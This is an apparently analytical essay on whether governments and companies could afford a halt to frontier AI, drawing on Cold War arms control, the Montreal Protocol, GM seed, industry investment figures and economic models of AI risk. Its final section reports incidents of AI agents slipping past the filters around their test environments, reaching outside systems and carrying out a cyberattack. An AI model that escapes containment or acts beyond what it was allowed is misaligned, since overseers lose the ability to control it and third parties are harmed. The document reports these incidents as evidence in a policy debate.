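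The Cold War evidence is mixed. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to a similar one in 1972, after satellites could count launchers. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" for a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them. In 1987 the two sides agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. These cases fit the monitoring explanation well, though the 1972 agreement also required little of the United States, which was not building the types of launcher that the agreement froze.

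The 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests fits too. Other countries could detect the banned explosions from a distance, but might have needed inspectors to detect underground ones. The missile-test ban considered in 1958 does not fit. American officials expected to be able to monitor it but rejected it because the United States was behind.

For weapons such as blinding lasers, the explanation based on monitoring partly overlaps with the one based on how much states give up. A small laser is easy to hide, and the 1995 ban included no inspections, but the ban could still work because a country would gain very little by cheating. In the model, states can manage with poor monitoring when $G$ is low, so the monitoring explanation also implies that weapons of little value are easier to ban.

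The model also leaves out what civilians would lose. Coe and Vaynman mention that, between the wars, the powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. They concede that this might have been too great an economic sacrifice and that their model does not cover such deals. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) likewise notes that states want to limit costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses. When a technology has both uses, either monitoring problems or the cost to the civilian economy can block a halt.

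Monitoring can't explain the decisions on the supersonic airliner or German reactors, because neither halt depended on a rival stopping as well. Cost is the better explanation there, and of these cases only Germany's decision in 2011 puts real pressure on the strong version:

| Case | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of continuing | Campaign | Outcome | Version that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
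| CFCs, United States, 1987 | Low: $21 billion | High: skin cancer and pressure from the Senate | Moderate, with an early consumer shift | Joined Montreal | Both |
| Greenhouse gases, United States, 1997–2001 | High: $325 billion | Low, by leading estimates | Too weak to win over the Senate | Did not ratify Kyoto | Both |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Moderate: bad publicity and rivals' lasers | Small and expert | Ban that includes the major powers | Both |
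| Landmines, 1997 | Low for most signatories, high for the United States in Korea | High: civilian deaths and loss of reputation | Very large | Ban without the United States, Russia or China | Both |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Low for Congress, high for Boeing | More subsidies, noise and possible ozone damage | Moderate | Cancelled | Both |
| German nuclear exit, 2000 | Low for the government | High: possible collapse of the coalition | Very large, over decades | Slow exit | Both |
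| German nuclear exit, 2011 | Moderate for leaders; the actual cost to society was €3–8 billion a year | High: lost votes and fear of an accident | Very large, after Fukushima | Faster exit | Weak; strong only if this loss counts as low |

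## What a halt in frontier AI would cost, and whom

Governments have mostly agreed to halts that cost little to the people who ordered them. A halt in frontier AI would probably cost much more to nearly everyone whose consent it needs, though how much depends on its scope. Campaigners have mostly asked companies to stop building stronger models, not to withdraw the ones they already sell. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two such demands from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. A 2025 statement opposed developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

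Supporters of a halt accept that it would have serious drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists several, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, and costs to industry and financial markets.

### Companies and investors

By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, largely on AI data centres (Stanciuc 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, citing Bloomberg). About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, some unrelated to data centres. Alphabet alone had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

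A halt would cost these companies the difference between what they expected to earn from their data centres and what they could still earn there, not $3 trillion. For example, a company might have promised to pay 100 in rent for a data centre, expecting to earn 140 there if models keep improving. If it could still earn 90 by running existing models, a halt would cost it 50, turning an expected profit of 40 into a loss of 10. The loss would be larger if customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving, and smaller if the landlord let the company out of the lease.

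The cost of a halt excludes money that companies have already spent, because they can't get it back whether they stop or carry on. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts that spending at over $1 trillion by July. The chips and buildings would remain after a halt but would earn less than their owners had planned.

Debts are a bigger problem, since lenders want repayment whether or not stronger models arrive. Morgan Stanley estimated that seven large technology companies had about $770 billion in debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets and roughly $3 trillion in commitments off them, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies in Bloomberg's count had raised $255 billion by June by borrowing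 and selling shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

A halt would save companies some money, because they could build fewer data centres. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Stanciuc notes that because of the build-out, Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and that the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off. If Gartner is right, a halt could spare shareholders some losses, much as cancelling the supersonic airliner spared American taxpayers. But the executives who ordered the spending presumably expect it to pay off, and the cost of restraint depends on what they expect.

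Share prices give a better idea of what owners would lose, because they reflect the profits that investors expect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held the largest initial public offering on record on 19 November. It raised about $81 billion and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's close, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it. Such an unstable price is only a rough guide, but investors are probably paying largely for models that Anthropic hasn't built yet.

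OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). A halt might reduce OpenAI's losses at first, because the company would spend less on training. But it spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, so it depends on investors, who might not want to fund a company that can't build better models.

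Adding these figures together would overstate the total, because many of them describe the same money. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a blog post, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the large cloud companies' future orders at over $1 trillion out of about $2 trillion. If that is right, much of what the cloud companies have promised to spend is for computing that these two labs have promised to rent. The labs need customers and investors to pay for it. A halt that hurt the labs could therefore quickly hurt their suppliers and their suppliers' lenders.

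Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were very profitable before the AI boom and could probably survive a halt, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell besides AI. In Germany in the 1980s, the diversified chemical companies gave way to protest against genetic engineering more readily than the drug specialists did. The diversified tech companies could likewise give way more readily than the AI specialists, although they have promised to spend trillions and the German chemical companies had made no comparable commitment.

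Anthropic's shareholders could do little to prevent a halt that its leaders wanted. A holding company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything, and a trust elects most of the board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). The founders could therefore stay in charge even if the share price fell sharply.

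A lab that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to its competitors, but if every lab stopped, each would roughly keep its place. Woolworths and Kress gave a similar reason in Austin for refusing to desegregate their lunch counters unless local stores joined them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company and its rivals must slow down, and he asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate on safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. This suggests that the main obstacle for some of these executives is what they would lose to rivals by stopping alone.

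### Comparing AI with GM seed

The GM seed industry was far smaller than the frontier AI industry is now. Worldwide GM seed sales were $2.3 billion in 1999, or about $4.6 billion in today's money, since American consumer prices have roughly doubled. In late November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year, eleven times as much, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Monsanto was worth over $25 billion in 1998, or about $50 billion in today's money. Anthropic was worth 35 times that after its first day of trading.

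The seed companies had more to lose than their 1999 sales suggest, because their market had grown about thirtyfold in four years and they expected it to keep growing. The comparison also leaves out who bore the losses. The seed companies with the most to lose were American and sold very little GM seed in Europe, so European ministers could ignore most of the damage. The leading AI companies are American too, but so is the government whose consent matters most. A European government that blocked frontier AI would be in a position closer to that of the ministers in 1999.

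### What the US government would lose

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes an upward revision of that figure to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of as much as $740 billion, a little over 2 percent of a year's American output. If a halt stopped half of that, the lost spending would equal about 1 percent of a year's output. The economy would lose less, because part of the money pays for imported chips and foreign data centres, and some of the workers would find other jobs.

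That would still be more than the 0.5 percent the United States expected the Montreal Protocol to cost, but much less than the 5.5 percent for Kyoto. A financial crisis, however, could make a halt far more expensive. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It also thought share prices looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

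The Bank was describing a risk that exists even without a moratorium, since disappointing profits could cause the same crash. If a crash is likely anyway, a halt would be responsible for only part of the damage. Voters might not make that distinction, though, and a president who ordered a halt just before a crash would probably get the blame for all of it.

The government may also become an investor. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted reports that senior officials had discussed buying stakes in the major AI companies. If the government did, a halt would cost it more because it would share directly in the companies' losses.

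Defence and intelligence agencies would lose something harder to value in money. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government before the public. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

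A country that finds such weaknesses first can protect its own networks, and perhaps read other countries' messages, before anyone else knows about them. If the United States had stopped and China had not, China might have found them first. But the discovery is also a reason to stop, because the next one may threaten systems that nobody can replace in time.

The Defense Department has resisted much smaller restrictions than a halt. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute shows how much the department values being free to use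 AI as it chooses. It is weaker evidence that the military needs the best models, since the department was willing to fall out with a company that makes them.

### What American officials say about a halt

American officials have mostly argued against a halt by pointing to China. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on AI, saying he did not want to do anything that would keep the United States from leading the world, and China in particular. He also mentioned the jobs AI was bringing, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026). In June he signed an order setting up voluntary tests of frontier models. In September, two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

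Others in Washington said much the same. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports on two of them. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold labs accountable for what they make but also stressed staying ahead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that companies that thought their technology unsafe could simply stop and did not need anyone to force them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump promised at the United Nations later that month to encourage AI rather than rein it in.

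This looks like a government that would lose too much by stopping, but Trump also said that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen", so he apparently sees little danger in carrying on. His refusal therefore fits both versions of the claim, and we can't tell from it what he would do if he believed the warnings. His behaviour in July suggests that he might be open to persuasion. After an OpenAI model went rogue that month, he suggested there might be further controls on AI development, Semafor reported. By September he was playing down the danger again.

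Public statements are also a poor guide to what a president would accept in a negotiation. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. A president about to bargain has little reason to announce that he might agree to a halt. Kratsios told companies to halt by themselves if they were worried, but he also said that talks with China about avoiding shared risks could be productive.

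Eisenhower's science advisers thought a halt would preserve the American lead, because warheads were approaching a limit. Johnson and Trump assume that the United States must keep going to stay ahead. Both arguments could be right, because AI has no known comparable limit and each generation of models helps to build the next, so a lead could grow over time. But Johnson's argument applies mainly to the United States stopping alone, and much less to a halt that China also kept.

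### What China would lose

China's government also sees AI as a source of growth and power. In 2017 it set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 it adopted a plan, "AI Plus", to spread AI throughout the economy. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment.

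Chinese institutions have nonetheless been more willing than the White House to discuss the danger of continuing to develop frontier AI. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

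China's practical steps have been more modest than the essay. In November its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Such standards would regulate the building of stronger models without stopping it.

Chinese officials could also suspect that a halt would lock in American superiority, since Chinese developers have far less computing power. The experts in Qi's article said that both sides of the American debate over slowing down wanted to contain China. The Soviet Union accepted a test halt in 1958 when it was behind, perhaps because its warheads were good enough for its purposes. China could reason the same way if it mainly wanted to spread existing AI through its factories and offices. It would have much more to lose if it expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power.

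Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when a halt would be in two states' own interest. In their model, each state chooses to race or to pause. Winning the race safely is worth 1, and losing control of a superintelligence means a loss of $C$ for both states, whichever of them built it. They put the risk of losing control from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers.

A simplified version shows how the model works. Suppose the states are evenly matched, losing the race is worth nothing, and each has an even chance of eventually winning safely if both pause. Keeping to a joint pause is then worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause is sure to win the race, but with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so it can expect $0.85 - 0.15C$. Breaking the pause doesn't pay as long as

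$$0.85 - 0.15\,C \le 0.5$$

which means that $C$ must be at least about 2.3. Each state would have to believe that losing control is more than twice as bad as winning is good.

Pausing alone is much less attractive, because the rival could still cause the catastrophe. In the full model, a state well ahead of its rival may win even if it pauses, so it can have reason to stop alone. But the rival may then race to overtake it. Both states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

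The model is close to the weak version of the claim, because a large enough fear can outweigh any prize. But nobody can measure $C$, and the governments may disagree about it. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements and opinion polls that the perceived danger is rising, but Trump's remarks in September suggest that not every leader sees it that way. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt.

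### What users and workers would lose

More than a billion people use AI. European shoppers who turned down GM food gave up almost nothing, but many AI users rely on the technology for work or study and would soon complain if a politician took existing models away.

A halt in building stronger models would take away only improvements that people haven't seen yet, which they are much less likely to miss. Many voters are also uneasy about AI. 凤凰网 reports that over half of American respondents to an August Pew Research Center survey were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. An October AP-NORC poll was headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). So although AI has far more users than GM food had buyers, those users may not put up much resistance to a halt that leaves their current tools alone.

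A halt would divide workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Many of them could lose their jobs. Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, and people in the affected occupations, such as marketing and customer service, might welcome a halt.

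### What society would lose

Society can lose much more or much less from a halt than any decision-maker does. If a halt made Anthropic worth $1 trillion less, its shareholders would be $1 trillion poorer. The world would lose the useful things Anthropic would have made, including benefits it couldn't charge for, but would also avoid any harm it would have done. A president or chief executive has little reason to weigh all these effects, especially when the benefits or deaths would come decades later.

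The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled this trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI makes people's consumption grow at a rate $g$ a year but brings a yearly risk $\delta$ that everyone dies. Society should keep using it until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so $v$ is now about 6.

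Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Then $g/\delta$ is 10, which is more than today's $v$ of 6, so the extra growth is worth the risk for now. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so $v$ rises. In one standard case, with a risk aversion of 2, $v$ equals $7c - 1$, where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's. Society should stop when $v$ reaches 10, which happens when people are 57 percent richer. At 10 percent growth that takes four and a half years, and the total risk of extinction by then is about 4 percent.

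The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If extra money loses value more slowly as people get richer, with a risk aversion of 1, society should continue for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop at once at either level of risk aversion, because $g/\delta$ falls to 5. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

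In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the technology. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI brings | Risk aversion close to 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

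People who already live comfortably would gain little from more money, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk for them. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they offer people extra years in return for the chance of dying in a catastrophe. If AI could double life expectancy to 200 years, as the last row assumes, giving it up permanently would be a very large loss. No company or government would feel most of that loss, because the people who would have lived longer will never know it.

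Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would disagree, and would accept less risk than his table allows. He also leaves out safety research, though he notes that it may be best to wait if waiting makes AI safer. The omission matters for a moratorium, because a society that later lifts the halt delays the benefits rather than losing them.

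*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models that kind of delay. A lab divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. The figures come largely from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one example, the group puts the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI at 75 percent if development goes at full speed. In Gan's main alternative, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety.

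If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, the cheapest plan of this kind needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent of that value. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is much less productive, reaching the same level of safety could take years of delay.

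Jones and Gan measure slightly different catastrophes, but their results can be read together. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 who expected AI to double life expectancy would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 29 percent. That person would reject full-speed development, which carries a 75 percent risk, and accept the slower path, which carries an 8 percent risk.

The value of a pause also depends on how labs use it. In Gan's model, a lab that used all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, as one proposal suggests, would learn nothing about safety, and existing AI systems would have more time to do harm. The best date for a pause is also uncertain. Gan cites a 2026 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one. Researchers may learn more from stronger AI systems, but until the pause begins, people face the risk without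 its protection.

Gan's plan also shows that the same delay can affect society and a company very differently. A loss of 13 percent over five years seems small beside a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. But customers would get no service for the first two years, because the lab would use all its computing power for research. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no sales revenue to pay their suppliers during that time, so they would need outside money to survive.

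## Whether the cost of an AI halt could be lowered

Supporters of a halt in frontier AI can argue that it need not cost as much as the industry's investments suggest. A halt could leave today's models in use, preserve the American lead over China, and bind every rival at once, each of which would lower its cost. Supporters can also point out that accidents are making it more expensive to continue, but that helps them only under the weak version of the claim that campaigns need stopping to be cheap.

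### Keeping today's models

The test halt of 1958 let the United States go on building warheads, and a halt in AI could have a similarly narrow scope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would ban new training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. But companies could go on selling the models they already have.

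In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the campaign group PauseAI also counts this as an advantage, saying that campaigners are not trying to regulate products people already enjoy and don't face many companies able to lobby or many workers who would lose their jobs. The point about products is a good one, but the point about companies and workers is no longer believable, given the size of the industry's investments and the number of people building data centres.

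The main weakness of a narrow halt is that investors expect most of the value to come from models nobody has built. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about 600 times OpenAI's yearly revenue. The figure is a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect, but investors who believe even a tenth of it are investing mainly in future models.

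If investors value a company at 100, with 20 coming from today's models and 80 from later ones, a halt that spares today's models saves only the 20. That part could grow, because a model that now becomes outdated within months would keep earning for years, or shrink, because competitors would catch up and undercut the price. Either way, the company would lose most of the 80. In 1958 Killian's office could say that the Hardtack nuclear tests had met nearly all important military requirements, but no AI company says anything similar about its current models.

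A narrow halt is also hard to keep narrow. The draft cites an estimate that, thanks to better methods, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After $t$ years, a run of $N$ operations can therefore do what once took

$$N \cdot 3^t$$

A training run just under the monitoring limit of $10^{22}$ would match one of today's $10^{24}$ runs after a little over four years, when $3^t$ reaches 100. Anyone could then legally train the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent, without inspection. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, but they include many of the most valuable employees of the companies that would have to comply. By contrast, the weapons laboratories could keep designing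 warheads during the 1958 halt.

Delay makes the problem worse. The draft warns that once a model exists that is dangerous just to run, or that can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Users would then lose something they already have. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a halt that spares existing products may be possible for only a short time.

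### Preserving the American lead

Eisenhower's science advisers argued that a halt to nuclear testing would preserve an American lead that further tests would erode. The United States now has a large lead over China in computing power, so a similar argument might persuade an American president to support an AI halt.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, measured part of that lead for the research group Epoch AI. They studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images and used the units' cooling capacity to infer how much power the computers inside could use. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill the buildings, and put the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used chip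 from the American company Nvidia. This is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye give the estimate a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2, so the gap is very large even at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

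The gap between two sites is an imperfect measure of the gap between the two countries. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, an even wider gap. But Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented amount at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 amount is twelve times what Huawei has in Inner Mongolia and nearly as much as Colossus 2. The American lead in models is much smaller than any of these hardware gaps. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

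It is unclear whether further development would erode the American lead in AI, as the science advisers expected further tests to erode the lead in warheads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects China's shortage of AI chips to worsen because demand is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's access to the fast memory that AI chips need to rise from one seventy-third of Nvidia's in 2026 to one eleventh by 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. China has the advantage in electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that its huge power plant construction programme could help it narrow the gap.

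If the gap is going to widen, the United States improves its relative position by carrying on, and the freeze argument becomes an argument against a halt. President Trump seems to see it this way. In September he told reporters there would be no brakes on American AI because "we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If the gap is going to narrow, a halt would preserve the American lead, which gives Washington a reason to agree and Beijing a reason to refuse.

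China might still agree if its leaders expected to fall further behind, if they thought existing AI was good enough for their purposes, or if they feared losing control of AI more than they disliked being second.

The United States could also offer China something in return for stopping, as it did with Britain in 1958, when it offered weapons data. MIRI's draft suggests that countries that join could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That access would be worth a lot to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Britain was an ally, and the offer would be riskier with China. If the halt broke down, Chinese companies could use the same chips to train stronger models, and the United States would have given away much of the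 lead that the halt was supposed to preserve. MIRI itself lists the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of a halt.

Companies could be just as suspicious of one another. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei may well be sincere, but a company in second place has less reason to want to stop while it is behind.

### Stopping together

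A company or country would also lose less by halting if its rivals halted too. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees who signed it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

An example shows how much this helps. Two companies split a market equally, and each can build a better model for 30. If only one does, it takes three-quarters of the market. The table shows what each company earns if better models leave the market at 200, and if they expand it to 300.

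| | Market stays at 200 | Market grows to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | 70 each | 120 each |
| Neither builds | 100 each | 100 each |
| Only one builds | 120 for the builder, 50 for the other | 195 for the builder, 75 for the other |

When the market stays at 200, a company that stops alone loses 20, because its earnings fall from 70 to 50. If both stop, each gains 30, because the race was only about market share and both were spending money to stay level. In the growing market, a company that stops alone loses 45, and if both stop, each still loses 20. A joint halt keeps them from losing sales to each other, but they still lose the extra sales that better models would have brought.

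The danger of AI could make both companies prefer a joint halt. If each also expected to lose 40 from accidents when both build, building would leave each with 80, compared with 100 from a joint halt. But each would do best as the only builder, earning 175 even after losing 20 to accidents. The more valuable better models are, the more a company gains by cheating, so a halt in a booming industry needs much better monitoring than a halt in a stagnant one.

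MIRI's draft relies on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would search for existing chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and allow no unmonitored group of chips larger than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services to catch banned research.

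At first, the inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. The draft concedes that this could leak sensitive information, a risk that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. This risk is probably worse for AI than for missiles, because the same data centre might serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

Inspections also can't stop a country that openly withdraws. The draft leaves chips intact so that people can keep using AI, and its drafters acknowledge that this would let a country resume training quickly. The Soviet Union ended the test halt in much the same way. Destroying the chips would give other countries years of warning, but people would also lose the models that a narrow halt is supposed to leave in use.

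PauseAI thinks a halt could begin without any of this. It argues that a ban in the United States, or even just California, would stop development of the most advanced models, because the rest of the world is far behind. It also notes that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and only Taiwan's TSMC can manufacture the chips. These bottlenecks would help a few governments restrict everyone else. But MIRI's draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up during an American pause. This agrees with Amodei's figure and makes PauseAI's hope that China could join "somewhat later" look optimistic.

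How much this matters depends on how long a halt has to last. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

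Trump and Xi took a small step in September, when they met and agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. MIRI's draft proposes to start with measures like these and work up to a full halt. That is a sensible way to build trust, but success with the early steps would be weak evidence that the later ones would succeed, because a government gives up almost nothing by sharing a warning.

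### Raising the cost of continuing

The fourth argument is that a halt would be expensive, but carrying on is becoming more so. Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 provided a good deal of evidence for this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a start-up. In September, it said that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites, according to Condon. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes another incident, on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filters around its test environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The article also reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got out. Two companies whose systems the models had reached didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

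Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. A lab that ignores these employees risks losing people it can't easily replace. Campaigners could add to this pressure. PauseAI says it protests outside AI labs partly because a company's reputation affects its customers, investors and recruitment. The German movement against genetic engineering influenced drug companies in roughly the same way in the 1980s.

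None of this makes a halt cheaper, so it can't help if the strong version is true. If the weak version is true, it could be decisive, but only if the decision-maker believes the danger is real. The incidents had not persuaded Trump of that by late September.

A company can also respond to an incident by fixing the fault that caused it. After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI blocked the route in two layers of its defences. Such a fix reduces the danger of continuing, or at least the visible danger, and removes the immediate reason to stop. Such incidents are therefore more likely to lead to short pauses than long ones. According to Axios, staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would be nearly the opposite of the halt campaigners want, because the companies would keep building new models while the public lost access to them.

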